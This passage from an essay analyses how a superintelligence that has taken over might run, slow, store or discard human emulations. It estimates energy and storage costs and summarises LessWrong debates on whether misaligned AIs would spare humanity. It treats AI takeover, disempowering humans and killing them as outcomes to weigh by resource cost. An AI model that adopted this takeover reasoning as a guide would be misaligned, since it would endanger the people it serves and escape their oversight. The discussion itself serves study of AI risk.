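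Slowness matters less if everyone Ruth knows is equally slow. If the superintelligence slows all of humanity together, people can still keep up with each other, and their conversations, careers and elections seem to them to run at the usual pace. They are all too slow to keep up with the superintelligence, but it could ignore people running at human speed too, because humanity lost most of its influence in the takeover.

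Any influence a slowed person kept would be hard to use. At a thousandth of human speed, a thirty-day notice of a change in Ruth's treatment would give her 43 minutes to read it, find a lawyer and appeal. At a millionth, she would have 2.6 seconds. The operator could count the thirty days in her time, but even at a thousandth of human speed it would have to wait 82 years for her answer. A faster mind could represent her, but she would have to trust it for longer than any government has existed.

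*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers how to protect humans whom machines have "outnumbered and outpaced". One idea is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the protections and pass them on to their successors. Slowed people would need something like this more than anyone else, because they couldn't react in time if the protections began to weaken.

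Some of what Ruth wants may also depend on clock time. A reader who commented on *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis that defends subjective time against Mogensen, cares about both subjective and clock time, because missing clock time would mean missing chances to change the world. Slowing Ruth would bring the day when a forest she planted has grown up closer in her experience, but a war she wants to help stop might end before she could do anything about it.

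### Who agreed to this?

If Ruth never finds out that the operator has slowed her, she will never object, but that is hardly consent. Slowing her changes her risk of death and her ability to influence events, even if it leaves every moment of her day unchanged.

The operator could easily ask Ruth for her consent before slowing her and give her a day to decide. She would need to know roughly how long she could expect to live, who could wake her and whether she could change her mind. A person who is paused can't withdraw consent, so she might set conditions in advance, such as a maximum length for each pause. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could review later changes to it and veto them. An operator could likewise ask an earlier saved state of Ruth to review a new schedule, although this would create a second Ruth each time.

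They also doubt that informed consent is always enough to protect a digital mind, especially when somebody has engineered the consent. An operator with full control of Ruth's program could adjust her until she liked running at a millionth of human speed. Even without tampering, consent means little if the alternative is deletion. Asking would still be worthwhile, because some people might prefer deletion, or a few years at full speed, to a long slow life among strangers.

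### A slow life now and a fast one later

One could reply that a slow life is better than none, particularly if somebody speeds it up later. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people who already exist and are running slowly can benefit from running faster. Speeding Ruth up would therefore count as helping her even on the view that morality concerns only existing people.

Suppose an operator promises to run an emulation at a millionth of human speed for a thousand years and then at full speed for good. If her risk of dying is one in ten thousand per calendar year, she has a 90% chance of surviving until the switch. She could then expect another 10,000 subjective years, so her expectation at the start is about 9,000. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the operator will keep its promise, she can expect about 90 subjective years. If she were certain to stay slowed, she could expect less than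 four subjective days.

The slow thousand years contribute less than nine hours to those totals. So this is an argument for keeping Ruth's state safe, which the operator could do by storing her without running her. Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend that developers keep the states of today's most advanced AI systems so that somebody can revive them and treat them better later. They suggest spending perhaps 0.1% as much on storage as on running the system. In the worked example, a year of storage costs about 0.35% as much as a year of running at human speed.

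Whether Ruth should welcome the arrangement depends on the alternative. Four good days are better than immediate deletion, but almost nothing compared with another forty years in her own body. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying young when one could have lived for a very long time may be a serious deprivation in itself. It also matters whether the faster life would be a good one, since an operator could speed up a miserable life too.

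The promise is the weakest part. A superintelligence that slowed people because running them at full speed took too much computing might speed them up once computing became plentiful enough. But if it cares about them only slightly, it may always have some other use for the computing, and Ruth couldn't make it keep the promise.

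## Do these options make running all of humanity a trivial expense?

Whether a superintelligence would need to run human emulations slowly depends on the resources it has. Just after a takeover, it would have today's data centres, disks and power stations. It might later build an industry that uses a good part of the sunlight reaching Earth, and eventually collect most of the output of a star. Running everyone at full speed could be impossible at first but eventually take a negligible share of its resources.

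### The energy bill

AI chips currently perform roughly 10^12 operations per joule at their peak rate. Ruth needs 10^18 operations per second at human speed, so she uses a megawatt, about 50,000 times as much as a living brain. Eight billion people would use 8×10^15 watts, more than 2,000 times the world's present electricity consumption. If emulations reached only 2% of their chips' peak rate, as the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku did, they could use fifty times as much electricity.

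Slowing everyone down a millionfold cuts the power for computing to 8 gigawatts, or one watt per person, which eight large nuclear reactors could supply. But Ruth's 34 disks draw about 340 watts when they are all spinning, so everyone's disks together would draw 2.7 terawatts, around three quarters of the world's electricity. The operator would have to keep nearly all of them switched off. Reading everyone's disks once a year to look for errors, which takes 33 hours per disk, would use an average of 1.3 watts per person, slightly more than the computing.

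Better hardware could save about as much energy as slowing does. At the Landauer limit, with a thousand erasures per operation, Ruth would use 2.9 watts at human speed and all of humanity would use 23 gigawatts. Reaching that limit would cut energy use more than 300,000-fold without reducing the time anyone experiences.

### Three budgets

The table compares the worked example with each budget, using world output of $120 trillion a year and the 2026 chip and disk prices from earlier.

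| Budget | Everyone at human speed | Everyone at a millionth of human speed | Storing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | $91 quadrillion of chips, or 760 years of world output | $91 billion of chips | $150 to $320 trillion of disks, or 1.3 to 2.7 years of world output |
| A tenth of the sunlight reaching Earth | 47% of the power | 5×10^-7 of the power | 190 million tonnes of disks |
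| The Sun | 2×10^-11 of the power | 2×10^-17 of the power | The same disks |

Today's computing hardware could run all of humanity if the emulations ran slowly enough. A trillion dollars' worth of AI chips, a generous guess at everything now installed, could run all eight billion people at about a hundred-thousandth of human speed, giving each of them nearly six minutes of experience a year.

However, the world's existing storage would hold only about 16 million people, even if the AI deleted all other data. At its current rate, Seagate would need about 9,000 years to ship enough disks for everyone, and the disks would need replacing every five years. Tape at a tenth of the price would still cost about three months of world output, which is far from trivial. Slowing people further wouldn't reduce the storage they need. The AI could run the 16 million people it had room for at about half a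 percent of human speed, giving them about two days of experience a year, but it would have lost almost all of humanity.

Earth receives about 1.7×10^17 watts from the Sun. If the AI's industry turned a tenth of that into electricity, it would have over 800 times as much power as humans now get from all their sources of energy. The disks for eight billion people would weigh about a tenth as much as the steel the world makes in a year, so such an industry could probably produce them easily. Running everyone at human speed, however, would take nearly half its power, and an AI that cares only slightly about people is unlikely to use that much on them. Slowing can reduce this to a small share, half a percent at a hundredth of human speed and about one part in two million at a millionth.

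On present chips, emulations must also run slowly to use less energy than living people. The average American uses about 10 kilowatts for everything, including heating, transport and industry. Emulating Ruth at human speed takes a hundred times as much, so it saves energy only if she runs below a hundredth of human speed or on better chips.

This stage might not last long. Suppose the AI devotes a millionth of its power to running people. For the sunlight industry, that is 17 gigawatts, enough to run them at about two millionths of human speed at most. If the industry spreads into space and doubles every year, the same share will be enough for full speed after nineteen years. Ruth would live through about seventeen months in that time, half of them in the final year.

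An AI with a star's output hardly needs to slow anyone. Slowing everyone a millionfold would save almost all the energy, but running humanity at human speed would use only two parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's output. Eighty subjective years for everyone would take about 2×10^25 joules, which the Sun gives off in a twentieth of a second. Leaving the Earth in sunlight would mean giving up about twenty times as much power as emulating everyone at full speed would use. The disks would weigh as much as an asteroid half a kilometre across.

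### If a brain needs more computing or memory

The real requirements could easily be a thousand times larger or smaller than those in the worked example.

| Requirement per person | Power for everyone at human speed | Share of the Sun's output | Disks for everyone | Base speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8×10^15 W | 2×10^-11 | $150 to $320 trillion | 0.0035 |
| 1,000 times the computing | 8×10^18 W | 2×10^-8 | $150 to $320 trillion | 0.0000035 |
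| A thousandth of the computing | 8×10^12 W | 2×10^-14 | $150 to $320 trillion | 3.5 |
| 1,000 times the memory | 8×10^15 W | 2×10^-11 | $150 to $320 quadrillion | 3.5 |
| A thousandth of the memory | 8×10^15 W | 2×10^-11 | $150 to $320 billion | 0.0000035 |

If a brain takes a thousand times as much computing, running everyone at human speed would take 46 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. The sunlight industry would have to slow people to a five-hundredth of human speed, even if it did nothing else. An AI with a star would still use only two parts in a hundred million of the star's energy output to run everyone at human speed.

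If a brain takes a thousandth as much computing, the lowest figure in the 2008 roadmap, the chips to run everyone at human speed would cost $91 trillion, less than the disks. Most of Ruth's running cost would then be storage, so slowing her down could cut that cost by at most 22%.

The result for today's economy depends mainly on memory. If each person's state, like Ruth's, fitted into one terabyte, storing everyone would take half the world's existing storage, and the disks would cost $150 to $320 billion. With another $91 billion of chips, the AI could run everyone at a millionth of human speed. The total is about what a few large technology companies spend on data centres in a year. This is the only row in which slowing makes running all of humanity cheap now. But a terabyte is a tenth of AI Impacts' lowest estimate, and about a hundredth of what the synapse strengths alone take up. It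 is hard to see how any compression could get that far without losing much of Ruth.

The conclusion about the star is safer, but it still depends on how much computing each person needs. At the top of the roadmap's range, each person needs 10^30 operations per second and 1.4×10^27 bytes. Running everyone at human speed would take the output of 21 Suns, and the disks would weigh about four fifths as much as the planet Mercury. An AI with one star would have to slow people a great deal or design much better hardware.

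### An AI that discounts the future

A person who prefers a dollar today to a dollar next year is discounting the future, and an AI might do the same. Let *c* be the computing cost of one subjective year, *L* the number of subjective years Ruth will live, and *ρ* the discount rate. At speed *s*, her life takes *L*/*s* clock years, and computing costs *cs* in each of them. The present cost of the computing is

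$$\int_0^{L/s} c\,s\,e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{c s}{\rho}\left(1 - e^{-\rho L/s}\right)$$

For a patient AI, which doesn't discount future costs, this is *cL* at any speed. With a positive discount rate, the cost falls as *s* falls. If Ruth's life is long enough in clock time, the bracket is close to 1, and halving her speed roughly halves the cost.

Storage follows the same formula with *M* in place of *cs*. For a patient AI it comes to the familiar *ML*/*s*, but for one that discounts it can't exceed *M*/*ρ*. At 2026 prices, eighty subjective years cost:

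| Speed factor | No discounting | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $183 million | $69 million |
| 10^-1 | $189 million | $7.9 million |
| 10^-2 | $247 million | $1.0 million |
| 10^-3 | $830 million | $346,000 |
| 10^-6 | $648 billion | $270,000 |

The patient AI should run Ruth at full speed so that it stores her for less time, while the AI that discounts the future should slow her down until storage accounts for most of the resources she uses.

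But the saving in the last column comes from postponing nearly all of Ruth's life. An AI that discounts at 3% gives almost no weight to anything more than two centuries away, and at a thousandth of human speed she lives through about ten weeks in that time. If the AI values her subjective years and discounts them at the same rate as the costs, a dollar of computing buys the same amount of discounted life at every speed. The added cost of storage makes a slow life worse value than a fast one. So running Ruth slowly is good value only for an AI that wants her to keep existing and doesn't much mind how little she experiences.

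### The price of a month's delay

Debate about whether an AI would spare humans has mostly concerned the resources needed to preserve the Earth, rather than those needed to run emulations. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that an AI could preserve the Earth for less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control. Keeping humans only as emulations might take about a trillionth or even less. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

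A trillionth of the reachable stars would supply far more energy than running all of humanity needs. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, an expanding civilisation could reach about four billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars. Running humanity at human speed needs two parts in a hundred billion of one star's energy output.

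Most of Greenblatt's estimate comes from lost time. An AI expanding as fast as possible would probably boil the oceans or take the Earth apart, so it would have to slow down a little to get people out of the way first. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. During any delay, the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In the comments on the LessWrong post, its author puts the expected loss at one galaxy for every few years of delay.

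If "every few years" means every four years, a month's delay loses a forty-eighth of a galaxy, or about two billion stars. That is five trillionths of everything within reach. Each second of delay loses about 800 stars, so running all of humanity at human speed for as long as a star shines uses less than the AI would lose in a trillionth of a second of delay. Running the emulations slowly reduces resource use that is already negligible by comparison, and it doesn't shorten the delay.

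Greenblatt had argued earlier that once AIs had secured their power, uploads would be barely cheaper than living humans, who would cost between one and a thousand times as much. One commenter on the *Notes* found this implausible and said the comparison should be between keeping people alive for generation after generation and storing them, without running them, until the AI finds someone who will trade for them. The commenter added that storing people would keep the AI's options open, since it could later reconstruct even the original solar system if a buyer wanted it.

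Greenblatt replied that the AI would mainly lose time, whether it kept people alive physically or uploaded them. To keep them alive physically, it has to build shelters and move everyone into them, or avoid wrecking the environment. To upload them, it has to round them up and scan them before they die. Once it has done either, giving humans an entire star would take far less than 10^-20 of the resources available. The commenter largely accepted that the initial delay was the main question.

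The commenter is right that storing people takes fewer resources than sheltering them, but both needs are small compared with a star's resources, and somebody has to scan Ruth before a disk can hold her. Scanning everyone quickly would be a huge job. The AI would have to scan about 3,000 people a second to finish eight billion in a month. If each brain produces a zettabyte of images, then every three seconds the images would take up as much space as the finished states of all eight billion people. The AI would have to process the images as they arrived and then delete them. It might instead preserve everyone's brains by vitrification and scan them later, but it would still have to gather the people.

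Skipping the scans would avoid almost all of the delay. The LessWrong post suggests that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could do this and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. New humans would eventually live in something like our culture, but Ruth and everyone else alive today would be dead.

Other commenters dispute whether even a short delay would be a small loss. Greenblatt suggests that the AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then pause only while people moved in. Leaving the Earth intact and doing more of the early growth in space would cause a longer delay, probably less than a year and almost certainly less than three. One reply is that even a small fraction of the galaxies is very valuable. If one galaxy is lost every four years, a three-year delay loses three quarters of a galaxy, or 75 billion stars.

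An AI that discounts the future loses far more from the delay. At 3% a year, putting everything off by a month loses it 0.25% of all the value it expects, half a billion times the patient AI's loss. Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason why a slight wish to keep humans alive might not be enough, and he applies this to AIs that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. The loss reaches one part in a million at a discount rate of about 0.001% a year. So although discounting makes Ruth's slow life look like a smaller sacrifice, it makes rescuing her look like a larger one. Greenblatt adds that most impatient AIs would be less interested in taking over and more willing to accept deals from humans.

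Slowing could still matter if several AIs were competing to expand and couldn't agree to hold back. Greenblatt worries that an AI which spent a substantial share of its resources on humans would fall behind. In the sunlight industry, running everyone at human speed would take half of an AI's power and probably make it lose the race. Running them at a millionth of that speed would hardly affect its chances, provided it had already scanned them.

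### Why pay even a small price?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deny that an AI would spare anyone just because doing so took few resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to humans would destroy them even if it had no particular wish to. He acknowledges that this doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent, which takes a separate argument.

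A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* repeats an analogy from Yudkowsky. If an AI encloses the Sun in solar collectors, leaving a gap that lets enough light through to the Earth would be like a billionaire giving you a few dollars, which the billionaire won't do.

The analogy between the Sun's light and a billionaire's fortune also applies to emulations. The Earth receives about 4.5×10^-10 of the Sun's light, and the same share of $200 billion is about $90. Running all of humanity as emulations is equivalent to $4 at human speed, and to four ten-thousandths of a cent at a millionth of that speed. A billionaire who has never heard of you won't send you any of these amounts. Similarly, slowing emulations down doesn't give an AI a reason to run them if it otherwise has none.

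The LessWrong post's author replied that billionaires face far more worthy causes than they could ever pay for, whereas humanity is a single, very conspicuous case. Another commenter pointed out that people spend money on endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve us. The person who brought up the analogy had already mentioned that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11's engines from the sea floor, but noted that recipients don't choose such gifts and that humans might get storage space for their brain scans. The post's author agreed that needing few resources "only helps up to a point", because the AI has to care about humans at least a little.

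Even an AI that cares a little about humans might not devote any resources to running them. One commenter on the *Notes* objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of what you have. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI deciding what to do with each galaxy might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still find a better use for every galaxy.

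Greenblatt replied that he means an AI that cares enough to actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even after learning how much it could do with that fraction, rather than one with only a slight preference. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural. He suggests that even people who mostly want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics think such caring is natural in humans but unlikely in a superintelligence.

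Their disagreement also affects whether slowing could help. An AI that puts every joule to its best use gains nothing by slowing Ruth, because a joule runs the same amount of her life at any speed. If another use of that joule is better, it remains better however slowly she runs. An AI that wants above all not to have killed her might give up a little energy to keep her alive but not a lot, so a schedule that uses less energy could save her life. Once it had stored her, though, that AI would have little reason to run her.

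A commenter pointed out that an AI could keep uploads paused until it met another AI that valued biological minds, and since such a meeting is very unlikely, the people would effectively be dead. The reply was that running some uploads takes so few resources on a cosmic scale that any motive at all would be enough. The energy requirements support this reply for an AI that has a star's energy. An AI that has only today's computers, or is in the middle of a race, has more reason to leave everyone on disk and may never run them.

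Greenblatt gives trade more weight than kindness. Aliens or other powerful beings might care about humans and compensate the AI for keeping them alive. In a later comment, he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if AIs care about that sort of trade and nobody outbids the beings who want humans kept alive. Soares, in a response copied into the comments on the *Notes*, thinks that any weak preference about humans would probably become distorted, so that something other than the people now living would best satisfy it. He also doubts that AIs would sell backups of humans to aliens, and says that most versions of this involve a step that most people would call death.

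Greenblatt estimates in the post that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die, and the chance of extinction would be 25%. He counts uploading someone without consent as death unless they would be fine with it on reflection. His figures are personal guesses, and no experiment or historical record comes close to testing them.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin puts expected deaths given a takeover much higher, at about 89%. One of his reasons applies directly to the argument based on how few resources humans would need. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into something more like delusion or deliberate malice than a careful plan. An AI that took over in that state might never calculate how many galaxies it would give up by keeping humans, let alone compare the resources needed to run them at different speeds.
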